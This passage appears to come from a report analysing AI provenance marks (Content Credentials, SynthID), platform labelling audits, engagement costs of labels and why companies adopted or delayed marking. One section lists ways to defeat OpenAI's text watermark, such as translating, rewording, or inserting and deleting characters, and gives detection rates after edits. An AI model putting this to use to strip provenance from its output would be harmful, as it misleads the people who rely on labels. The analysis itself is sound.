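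Platforms labelled uploads with Content Credentials much more often than other uploads. They labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that had Content Credentials (74%), six of the 14 with only other metadata (43%), and two of the seven with no machine-readable mark (29%). These percentages are rough because there were so few files, but the order of the three groups makes sense.

Platforms sometimes failed to label files even when the manifest was readable. TikTok says it detects C2PA metadata, but it missed both OpenAI files, the Runway image and one of the two Adobe files. X does not say how it detects AI content. All seven files it labelled had Content Credentials, so it presumably reads them in some form, but it missed the four from Adobe and CapCut.

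Instagram and YouTube each labelled a Luma file whose only readable mark was a logo in the picture, so they must have looked at the content itself or at something else about the upload. YouTube had introduced an internal detection system in May. A platform's labelling rate is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it honours provenance marks, and the rate may rise while the platform still ignores manifests.

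### What survives the upload

Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded what they could and ran the same four checks again. The apps let them download only videos from Instagram, only images from X, and both from TikTok. They retrieved the YouTube videos through the uploader's own account.

The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, except for the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can read, which include SynthID. Only four of the 17 files originally had SynthID. For most of the others, the platform's copy no longer contained the generator's statement that AI had made the file.

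TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new signal to downloaded files. The signal recorded the label TikTok had applied, and it appeared in both ordinary metadata and Content Credentials. YouTube added C2PA data to some files, and the other platforms mostly added nothing.

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that platforms preserve manifests and suggests using watermarks to recover lost ones. Recovery works only if the next platform runs the right detector. The audits so far provide little evidence that platforms do this, since no platform in the September test named watermark detection among its methods. TikTok's practice is more immediately useful because any platform that already reads Content Credentials could also read TikTok's signal.

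### Labels that viewers have to look for

In August 2026 TikTok and X showed all their AI labels directly on the post. Instagram and YouTube put some only in the description, one or two taps away. Among the AI-labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% on Instagram and 82% on YouTube had a label directly on the post.

YouTube's labelling has probably improved. Kuipers collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from YouTube and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and found that most YouTube labels appeared only in the expanded description. The wording has also become clearer, from "Altered or synthetic content" on the Washington Post's video, which doesn't mention AI, to "Made with AI" in 2026.

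Platforms may hide a label deliberately. According to Meta, Instagram and Facebook show "AI info" on posts whose marks indicate that AI created them. If the marks indicate only that someone used AI to modify the content, the information goes into the options menu. The distinction is sensible in principle, because without it a holiday photo with a slightly retouched sky would get the same label as a fabricated scene of a riot. But it does not explain the September results, because Instagram seems to have put the notice for all four in the description, even though Adobe and CapCut had generated their files from scratch.

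Creators' own disclosures can be just as easy to miss. AI Forensics, a research group that audits platforms, found in 2025 that TikTok users often buried these disclosures in a long list of hashtags. An assessor should report two rates for each platform, one for any disclosure and one for labels that viewers see without tapping anything.

### Deepfakes already in circulation

Upload audits test an easy case, because the auditor uses well-known generators, leaves the marks alone and posts the file straight away. People who want to deceive can't be counted on to do any of this, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined content already on the platforms.

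At the end of August 2026 they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen were about subjects where a fake could do public harm, such as "war", "police" and "migrants". The other five were about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts.

Labels appeared on 34% of the collected posts on Instagram, 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. We can't rank the platforms by these numbers, because nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-made. X may label a smaller share of its AI content, or its search results may contain less of it.

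To find out what platforms missed, the researchers drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and examined them by hand. They judged 177 to be at least partly generated or manipulated. Of these, 75 were deepfakes under the European Commission's guidelines, meaning roughly that they looked like genuine recordings of something that exists or could exist. The 400 posts from the public-harm keywords contained 43 of the deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label. Among all 75 deepfakes, those with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

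The paper's abstract calls these 14 labels "platform-applied", which is a little misleading. The researchers counted any standard AI label on the post, including those that creators had switched on themselves, and on X and YouTube they could not tell creators' labels from the platforms' own. The share that platforms labeled on their own may therefore be lower than 33%. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone would allow a true share from about 20% to 48%.

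The annotators could also miss convincing fakes, because they called a post AI-made only when they saw clear visual signs. Five posts in which they found none turned out to have an AI label. Other convincing fakes presumably had no label, and the study would have counted those as real or unclear. If convincing fakes are less likely to have labels than clumsy ones, the 33% figure is too high.

Even so, the gap between 33% here and 61% in the upload test is informative, particularly since only the 33% includes creators' labels. Some of these deepfakes probably came from generators that add no mark. Others may have lost their marks through cropping, deliberate removal or an earlier upload to another platform. Labelling was much more common on posts that the researchers found through AI keywords, presumably because creators who write "madewithai" in a caption are more willing to switch on the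 label. Viewers of those posts need a label less, since the caption already discloses the use of AI.

### Why the audits do not form a trend

Most of the comparison between the audits is unsound, although it seems to show rapid progress. The audits reported 33% in October 2025 and 61% in September 2026, and Instagram's figure rose from 14% in March to 82%.

| Audit | Test files | Platforms | Result |
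|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | AI images and videos in 516 posts | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 posts labelled (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight | One disclosure, no credentials kept |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files from three companies | Same five as in October | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn, Pinterest) |
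| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 uploads labelled (61%) |

The September test left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best performers in March, and added X, which did worst. It used ten tools, compared with Indicator's three, and weighted them about equally. Its Instagram figure is based on 17 files, and six of the 14 labels it counted apparently appeared only in the description.

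Using only the three companies from the March audit makes the comparison fairer. In September Instagram visibly labelled all five of their files. Five files is a very small sample, but a platform that still labelled 14% of such uploads would be very unlikely to label all five. Instagram had also started labelling OpenAI and Google files, whose manifests it had apparently ignored in March. Instagram probably improved, but these tests can't measure by how much. TikTok labelled three of the same five files.

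Indicator's two audits are the closest to a proper series because they covered the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. But Google began adding C2PA metadata more consistently between the audits, so a platform's score could have improved without the platform changing anything.

Progress can also reverse. YouTube put a disclosure on The Washington Post's Sora video in October 2025, and IPTC reports that YouTube labelled all of Indicator's OpenAI files in March 2026. In September, YouTube failed to label the OpenAI video, even though the file had valid Content Credentials. A single video isn't enough to tell whether YouTube or OpenAI had changed something. An auditor could find out by reposting a fixed set of files every few months, along with new files from the current versions of the same tools.

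The platforms have changed their rules again since September. Hutchinson reported in November that X was testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts (*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). On 2 December Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that creators had not labelled (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). It conceded that its systems "may not always get this right". The rule also covers Facebook and includes images, which Meta had previously exempted (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

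Meta's new rule presses creators to disclose, so it could considerably increase the number of labels even if Instagram doesn't read or keep any more manifests. Future auditors will have to count creators' labels separately from automatic ones, or they will credit the provenance system with labels that resulted from the rule's penalty.

### From the generator to the label

Multiplying the rates for marking and labelling gives a rough idea of how much AI content ends up with a label. In the 2025 count of 50 image generators, 38% marked their output. In September 2026 platforms labelled 61% of test uploads. If both rates held generally,

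0.38 × 0.61 ≈ 0.23,

so about 23% of AI content would carry a label, and 77% would not.

The calculation assumes that all generators produce the same amount of content, although a few large companies probably make most AI images. It also assumes that marks survive until the upload and that unmarked files never get a label. It assumes that platforms recognise every generator's marks equally well, but they labelled all the uploads made with Gemini and only one of the seven made with Kling. Finally, it combines a figure for image generators from before the EU mandate with a figure for images and videos from after it.

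| Change | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Count only generators that marked every image (28%) | 17% |
| Use the labelling rate for uploads with a machine-readable mark (34 of 52, or 65%) | 25% |
| Count only labels that seem visible without opening the description (49%) | 19% |
| Suppose half of all marks disappear before the upload | 12% |
| Suppose a few big generators dominate, so that 93% of images start with a mark | 57% |

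The last two rows use invented figures, including the 93%, which comes from the made-up market in the discussion of SynthID's totals. Labels on unmarked files would raise every row. Creators applied about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, and some platforms evidently detect AI content without a mark. If a fifth of unmarked files got a label in one of these ways, the first row would rise from 23% to about 36%.

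The true figure is therefore probably above 23% for everyday AI content on the big platforms, but it could easily be lower for deceptive content, since forgers can avoid or remove marks.

Which stage needs fixing first also depends on the weights. If only 38% of AI images start with a mark, perfect labelling of marked files would still leave 62% of AI images unlabelled, so more generators would need to add marks. If 93% start with one, platforms account for far more of the missing labels than generators do. Choosing between these estimates would require data on how many images each generator produces.

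## Working out which incentives drove uptake

Big AI companies mark most of what they generate, while platforms label it patchily, and much of the difference comes from what each stands to lose. Adding an invisible mark takes an AI company some engineering time, and hardly any customer notices. A platform that shows a label risks getting fewer likes and angering photographers, while most of the benefit goes to viewers, who don't pay for it. Expected regulation and Google's ready-made watermark probably did more to drive the 2026 rush to add marks than elections or customer demand did, although several of these causes arrived together and are hard to separate.

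### Who pays and who gains

An assessor can start by asking what each actor gives up, what it gains, and whether it would still take part if nobody else did. The last question matters because a provenance mark is of little use if nobody reads it. The answers below are judgements, and access to company accounts might change a few of them.

| Actor | What it pays | What it gains | Worth doing alone? |
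|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe and other toolmakers | Development, including code it gives away | A feature to sell to brands and publishers | Probably |
| Large generators | Engineering | Less blame for deepfakes, easier legal compliance | Probably |
| Small generators | Engineering, spread over fewer customers | Very little | No |
| Camera makers | Secure key storage, certificates, embarrassment if the security fails | A selling point for news photographers | For some models |
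| Newsrooms | New software along the whole production chain | A defence against forged reports | Rarely, while readers see no label |
| Platforms | Engineering, perhaps engagement, disputes over wrong labels | Reputation, more trust from users | Not while few files carry marks |
| Advertisers | Clicks on labelled ads | Protection against charges of deception | Only where an ad could mislead |
| Users | Likes, if they post AI content themselves | Better information about what they see | They depend on everyone else |

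Users say they want labels. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 76% of US adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell AI content from human-made content. Only 12% felt very or extremely confident that they could. But users don't pay platforms for labels, and few are likely to leave Instagram over missing labels, so this demand creates little commercial pressure.

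The companies near the top of the table still depend on those further down for their metadata to reach viewers. In its 2024 post on provenance, OpenAI wrote that viewers would learn nothing from metadata unless platforms and other intermediaries retained it. OpenAI could get credit for marking its images whether or not they did.

### Six explanations and their rivals

**Product differentiation** fits Adobe best. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative lists Content Authenticity for Enterprise, a product for brands and publishers worried about copyright and brand integrity, among the achievements of 2025. In May 2026 Google also launched a paid interface that businesses can use to detect AI content, for example to catch insurance fraud. Reputation is a rival explanation for Adobe, since it makes Photoshop, whose name became a verb for faking pictures, and it started in 2019, long before it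 had an image generator or the enterprise product. Differentiation explains phones and cameras less well, because signing photos no longer sets a company apart once a competitor does it. Better evidence would be buyers paying more for a camera that signs photos, which a count of supporting models can't show.

Timing gives considerable support to **reputation around the 2024 elections** as an incentive. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their promises, which carried no penalties, included working towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-made images, audio and video.

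Some of this work was already under way. OpenAI had announced Content Credentials for its DALL·E 3 images in January, in a post about the elections, and Meta had announced its labelling plan ten days before Munich. ExtremeTech attributes Meta's plan to the US campaign, but it also describes an outdated policy on manipulated media, which gave Meta a reason to act regardless of the election. The policy dated from 2020, when realistic AI content was much rarer, and an altered video of President Biden had circulated on Facebook in May 2023.

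Elections explain some announcements, but not the growth in uptake. If they had been the main cause, uptake should have slowed after November 2024, but most of SynthID's marked files and most of the generation services known to attach Content Credentials date from at least a year later. Each campaign does renew the motive, and Meta named AI transparency as a priority for the 2026 US midterms.

**Customer and procurement demands** have the least evidence behind them. Canon first offered signing to news organisations, which suggests that professional buyers wanted it, although companies also test immature features on friendly customers. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, has a disclosure framework that requires C2PA metadata, according to *Future of Marketing Briefing*, an automatically updated news summary. That could push agencies to choose tools that write credentials,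 but the framework is voluntary, and agencies that ignore it may not lose contracts.

User complaints may have had more effect than customer orders. In February 2026 the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu restricted the reach of unlabelled AI posts after users objected to videos impersonating public figures. But Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* adds that Chinese regulators were increasing their scrutiny of such content at the same time.

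**Free open-source code** makes joining easier. The Content Authenticity Initiative believes that only an open specification with open-source software could have worked. That may be right, but free code can't explain the timing of uptake, because the full standard has been free since January 2022 and most generation services that now use it adopted it years later.

**Ready-made watermarking** from Google is a better candidate, because it became available to other companies shortly before they adopted it. Nvidia adopted Google's SynthID in 2025, and OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images in May, and OpenAI extended it to audio on 31 July. Apple promised in June that images from its generator would carry SynthID, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground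 Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026), but in November Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* still listed Apple as a partner coming "soon".

OpenAI is an informative case because it could already build watermarks. It had put an audio watermark in Voice Engine and visible ones on Sora videos. Google's offer probably explains why OpenAI chose the image watermark it did better than it explains why OpenAI wanted one in the spring of 2026, a few months before the EU's marking duty began to apply.

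Google gains from sharing, since a detector that recognises several companies' output is more useful than one that recognises only Google's. Not every company has accepted the offer. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and that the Chinese company ByteDance offers a separate detector for content from TikTok, CapCut and its other tools. Both companies compete with Google's YouTube, while most of the adopters named so far do not. This may be a coincidence, but a platform has an obvious reason to avoid depending on a rival's detector.

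**Expected regulation** is the incentive with the clearest single piece of evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU only, and gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. If users had been asking for marked text, OpenAI would have had little reason to limit it to the EU. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes several large model companies introducing text watermarks when the Act's requirement took effect in August.

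The case that regulation drove uptake is weaker for images. OpenAI began marking them in early 2024, and its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which endorses the EU transparency code, presents the code as building on that earlier work. But EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so OpenAI may have started partly in anticipation of regulation. The Content Authenticity Initiative writes in a single post both that its membership did not grow because of regulation and that regulation "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025".

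### Why marks spread faster than labels

By early 2025 most companies that ran their own image models were marking their output, but platforms were further behind. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a survey of 40 popular platforms, carried out between April and June 2025, in which only 18 had rules for labelling AI content.

Invisible marks don't make the product worse, which is what matters most to companies that run AI generators. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that neither providers nor users would tolerate a watermark that materially lowered quality. Images, video and audio leave plenty of room to hide a signal. Text leaves less, and computer code less still, because there are fewer acceptable ways to write the next word or line. This may be part of why companies marked text last, and why it took a law to make them do it.

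A company that runs a generator also knows for certain that AI made the file. A platform has to infer it from a mark that may be missing, damaged or in a format it can't read, and is blamed if it gets this wrong. The generator's company can act by itself, while a platform that builds a label for Content Credentials gains almost nothing until other companies attach them to their files.

None of these incentives apply to small generators with no reputation to protect. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that many of the tools behind AI images online have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Some of their customers presumably prefer images without provenance marks.

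### What labels cost in likes and clicks

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), the biggest field study of AI labels, compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI content. The study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer comments and shares combined, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

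Carney and colleagues also found a drop in eight preregistered experiments, whose design and analysis were fixed in advance. They attributed it to viewers assuming, when they saw the disclosure, that the creator had put in less effort, and feeling less connected to the creator. Neither dislike of AI in general nor worries about quality explained the drop. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seems to take skill, Photoshop's neural filters.

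Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports much larger numbers from two online experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer. The researchers showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and the "AI-enhanced" label by about 24. For informative posts, the drops were about 27 and 13. The researchers asked participants to react to a post with a label they could hardly miss, so a platform shouldn't expect losses that large from people scrolling past.

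Advertisers have the most to lose from disclosing AI use. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, Ghose, Lee and two co-authors found that ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks per view than ads by human experts, but disclosing AI's role cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures held for the same ad, disclosure would turn a 19% gain over the human-made ad into an 18% loss (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82). A separate field study, *AI in disguise*, used data on more than 16 billion ad views and found that AI-generated images outperformed human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. Advertisers therefore evidently have a strong interest in keeping provenance labels out of viewers' sight.

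MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third* reports that the IAB's August 2026 framework cites the 31.5% figure to argue for labels only where AI use could mislead people. That position is reasonable on the merits, but it also costs the IAB's members the least.

Several studies found no loss, or even a gain:

- Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images. An "AI-generated" label made people believe the posts less, by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. It barely changed whether they said they would share them (down 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, neither statistically significant).
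- A 2025 study of 911 people, which Sherlock Communications summarises, found that labels helped people recognise AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share.
- Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao with 479 people in China. Those who saw an AI disclosure on a screenshot of a product video were more willing to engage with it, although they rated its quality lower.
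- Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, found that plays and likes for AI videos fell after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. But labelled AI videos did better than unlabelled ones.

The last result is hard to interpret because creators who disclose may also make better videos. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The experiment with 479 people used a still picture and asked about intentions, so it is weak evidence of what people do in a feed.

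Wittenberg's result is more reliable, and it can be reconciled with the TikTok data. If labels reduce likes by weakening the bond with a creator, they should matter little for a misleading news picture posted by a stranger. The ad results fit this explanation less well, because few people feel close to a banner ad. A loss of several percent seems a fair guess for posts by influencers and other creators, with larger losses possible for ads and perhaps none for news images.

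A platform loses much less than the creator does. If a tenth of all posts carry a label and each gets 7% fewer likes, total likes fall by at most 0.7%, and by less if people like the next post instead. The experiments measure the penalty on a single post, and none shows how much time people spend on a platform once it labels AI content widely. Explanations of why platforms hold back that cite these studies need to distinguish the platform's loss from the creator's.

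Platforms can also lose less engagement by making labels easy to miss, and Wessel argues that many do this on purpose. Labels that go unnoticed don't inform users, however. Sørensen reports Wessel's claim that, on Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. In May 2026, YouTube instead announced more prominent labels, directly below standard videos and on top of short ones.

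Visible labels can mislead people too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more sceptical of true claims the images illustrated, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" when their metadata indicated AI use. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by PetaPixel in which removing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label.

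The metadata was accurate, since Photoshop had used generative AI on the speck. The mistake was Meta's wording, which turned a record of one small edit into a claim about the whole picture. Meta acknowledged that the label had surprised many creators in its account for Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. It changed the wording to "AI info" that summer, but the label could still appear on the same photographs. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* doubted that the change would protect photographers much.

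The episode gave people the wrong incentives, because photographers who left an honest record in the file got a label they could have avoided by deleting the metadata before posting. It also showed platforms that people complain loudly when their real photographs are labelled as AI but not when their deepfakes go unlabelled, so a cautious platform will label too little.

The same thing may soon happen with Apple, which will put a SynthID watermark on real photographs edited with its AI features as well as on generated images. If a platform treats any SynthID signal as proof that AI made the picture, many iPhone owners will have their lightly edited photos labelled as AI-made.

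### A threshold model

A simple model puts these incentives together. Suppose a platform displays labels if

b·n + r > c + e.

Here n is the share of content that arrives with credentials, b is the benefit to the platform when all content does, r is the reputational gain from labelling, c is the engineering cost and e is the lost engagement. The benefit depends on n because if only one AI image in fifty has a label, users learn almost nothing about the other 49. The platform has to build the same system whatever n is.

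With b = 10, r = 1, c = 2 and e = 3, the platform displays labels if 10n + 1 > 5, or n > 0.4. If it expects a penalty of 2 for not labelling, the condition becomes 10n + 1 + 2 > 5 and the threshold falls to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities for a real platform, but the model can show which quantities matter most.

| Change to the example | Share of content with credentials needed |
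|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Expected penalty of 2 for not labelling | 0.20 |
| No lost engagement (e = 0) | 0.10 |
| Twice the lost engagement (e = 6) | 0.70 |
| Wrong labels cost 3 when all content carries credentials | 0.57 |

The last row adds a problem like the "Made with AI" dispute. As more files carry marks, more real photographs are wrongly labeled. This harm grows with n, so the condition becomes (10 − 3)n + 1 > 5.

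The model also shows how platforms can get stuck. At n = 0.35 every platform in the example waits, although all of them would label at 0.45. Generators have less reason to add marks if nobody reads them, and each platform that strips marks lowers n for the next one. A penalty could get platforms to start labelling, and it might later become unnecessary if labelling encouraged enough generators to mark their files to push n above 0.4.

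Instagram's treatment of real photographs fits the model fairly well. It started labelling AI images in 2024, when several large generators were already marking their images but only a few expensive cameras signed theirs. If lost engagement were its only concern, we would expect it to have started with camera photos, because a notice that a picture is genuine is unlikely to put anyone off. Signed photos became more common with the Pixel 10 in 2025, and in May 2026 Google announced that Instagram would start labelling camera-captured media.

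The example matches the direction of the change but not the level. Most phones are not Pixels, so n for real photographs can't have risen very far, and the example still requires an n of 0.1 even when labels don't reduce engagement. Google and Meta also both sit on C2PA's steering committee, so the change may have come more from a conversation between the two companies than from crossing any threshold.

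TikTok doesn't fit the example, because it began reading Content Credentials in May 2024, when hardly any AI video carried them. With n close to zero, the left side is about 1 and the right side is 5, so TikTok should have waited. C2PA (2026) later praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation". Meanwhile, TikTok creators were losing likes on posts they disclosed as AI-generated.

Two explanations could rescue the model. First, TikTok's reputational gain, r, may have been unusually large, because the US Congress had passed a law in April 2024 to force its sale or ban it. Second, TikTok can label some content without waiting for other companies' marks, including anything creators disclose and the output of the popular AI tools made by its owner, ByteDance. The October 2025 audit supports the second explanation, because the only test content TikTok labelled came from its own in-app tool.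 The first is too convenient. If an assessor can raise r whenever a platform labels early, the model will fit every case and predict nothing. A high r therefore needs separate evidence from before the decision, such as a pending law or a run of bad press.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a different forecast. It analyses platforms that require creators to disclose AI use, detect violations imperfectly and penalise the creators they catch. Creators decide whether to use AI and whether to admit it, and viewers discount labelled content. Requiring disclosure can raise the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from using AI. If it is very good, the rule drives away content that the platform would profit from.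 Creators as a group always lose under the rule.

The threshold model implies that platforms will label more as marks spread. Wu and colleagues expect enforcement to start strict, loosen into partial screening as AI improves, and finally disappear. AI video improved a lot during 2026, yet Instagram tightened its disclosure rule in December. That counts against the predicted loosening for now, although AI content may not yet earn Instagram enough for the later stages to begin.

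## Telling defection from delay and inability

A platform that stands to lose from labels hasn't necessarily chosen to leave them out. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that consistent labelling takes coordination that platforms seem "either unwilling or unable to undertake". An assessor needs to know which, because that determines whether a company that doesn't read manifests needs better software or a penalty. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will.

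Quinn is probably right about the largest platforms, but his diagnosis fits few of the other well-known failures. Meta's is the only fairly clear broken promise among eight documented cases. Several other companies seem never to have promised to do what critics blame them for not doing, and Nikon tried and failed.

### Four questions

1. What exactly did the company promise? The answer should be a sentence with a date and a product in it. A seat on C2PA's steering committee doesn't count as one.
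2. Could the company do it? The best evidence is that it already does the same thing in another product, or that a competitor does.
3. Did it do it for its own products but not for others'? A platform that labels images from its own generator has already built the label and faced the complaints, so all that remains is to read other companies' marks.
4. What did it say when someone showed it the gap? A useful answer gives a cause that outsiders can check and a date for the repair.

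A company defects most clearly when it doesn't do something it promised and could have done. A company that promised nothing may still withhold something the scheme needs and that it could supply, which is a weaker kind of defection, more fairly called "holding back". Inability means that the company tried and failed, or that nobody else has managed it either. Delay is the hardest to recognise because a company that will keep its promise next year looks the same today as one that never will.

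Waiting helps to separate them. Suppose that half of all companies that make a promise mean to keep it, that these take a year on average, and that their chance of finishing is the same in every month they are still working on it. If a company has nothing to show after t years, the chance that it is merely slow is

e^(−t) / (e^(−t) + 1),

or 38% after six months and 12% after two years. The inputs are invented, and a company that has published a date or finished part of the work deserves more patience than this.

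The four questions favour companies that make vague promises, because a firm that only ever "supports" a standard can hardly break its word. An assessor should count a vague promise against the scheme that accepted it, not in the company's favour.

### X left, then partly returned

Twitter helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. Parsons, in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*, credits Twitter with co-writing the initiative's technical white paper. C2PA (2021) welcomed Twitter to a committee set up to develop technical standards. Twitter therefore mainly took on helping to write a standard, rather than adding a label to its own site by a particular date.

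Twitter, now X, left the Adobe-led initiative after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. IP CloseUp's *TikTok and Google Join Adobe-led Initiative* (2024) reports the departure, citing IEEE Spectrum, and The Verge adds that the company left "without explanation". When The Verge asked about AI labels, X pointed to its policy against deceptive AI media. It gave no details of enforcement beyond its reliance on user reports and community notes, the corrections that users attach to posts.

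X could evidently have done more earlier, since it began showing "Made with AI" labels in January 2026. Grok's image generator, which now belongs to the same company, started attaching Content Credentials in April. X doesn't seem to reserve its labels for Grok, since it also labelled files from several competitors in the September upload test.

X broke no specific promise that an outsider could have enforced by leaving the initiative, and leaving was arguably more honest than staying and doing nothing. There is a better complaint under the Munich election accord of February 2024. X had already left the initiative when it promised in the accord to work towards marking realistic AI content, and its labels came almost two years later. But "working towards" is so loose that X could say it had been doing so all along.

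### Meta's two gaps

Meta joined C2PA's steering committee on 5 September 2024. The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024) presents this as a continuation of Meta's announcement that February of support for Content Credentials. Eighteen months later, an Indicator audit found that images and videos from Meta's AI site, meta.ai, seemed to carry no Content Credentials. Harris took the results as confirmation that the tested companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

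The missing credentials on meta.ai were embarrassing, but the site's generator did mark files as AI-made using ordinary photo metadata, and supporting a standard doesn't clearly mean putting it in every product. The gap on Instagram was more serious because Meta had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI images, yet two years after the announcement Instagram apparently still didn't read them.

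Inability is a poor explanation for this, because LinkedIn had shown information from Content Credentials since May 2024. Instagram did apparently read the metadata written by Meta's own generator, which looks like Meta favouring its own products. But the advantage was small, since IPTC (2026) notes that Instagram recognised only some of Meta AI's images.

Meta told The Verge that it was continuing to implement C2PA's standard and was evaluating its approach to labelling as AI evolved. The reported answer describes a delay but includes no cause or date. Later events partly support this account. By September 2026 Instagram labelled the OpenAI and Google files in the upload test, and in November Meta's AI agent, Muse, began attaching Content Credentials.

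But Article 50 had begun to apply in August, so nobody can tell whether Meta would have closed either gap without it. On balance, Meta broke its promise about Instagram for a long time and then largely kept it, possibly because of the law.

### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it marked any ChatGPT text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project told the newspaper.

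OpenAI gave its reasons on the day the story appeared, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put audio and images first because it considered them riskier than text. The text watermark was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that detection could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and that even a low rate of false alarms would add up over huge volumes of text.

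These reasons are respectable, but they are probably not the only ones. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly also feared people would use ChatGPT less. Lack of public support doesn't explain the decision. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Willison (2024).

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a promise by leaving text unmarked, since the Munich accord covered only images, audio and video. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would watermark text in response to the AI Act. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain, and that business customers anywhere can switch it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API. The company can therefore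 mark text outside the EU, but has chosen not to for ordinary ChatGPT users there.

OpenAI's text watermark is still weak. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) when OpenAI tunes it so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

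Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of that length, 100 of them from ChatGPT. The detector would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag nine, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the students had all changed a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag 17 and still wrongly flag nine, so about a third of the accusations would be false. OpenAI is giving researchers access to detection first, which is sensible given these numbers.

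OpenAI's technical objections were thus real, but they can't have been decisive, because in 2026 it released a watermark with much the same weaknesses. The European Commission (2026) published a study that called existing ways of marking text promising, with reservations. Competition may explain the wait better. A company that marks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't, whereas a law binds both. Anthropic also introduced a text watermark for Claude to comply with Article 50, according to UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

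### Samsung, Apple and the camera makers

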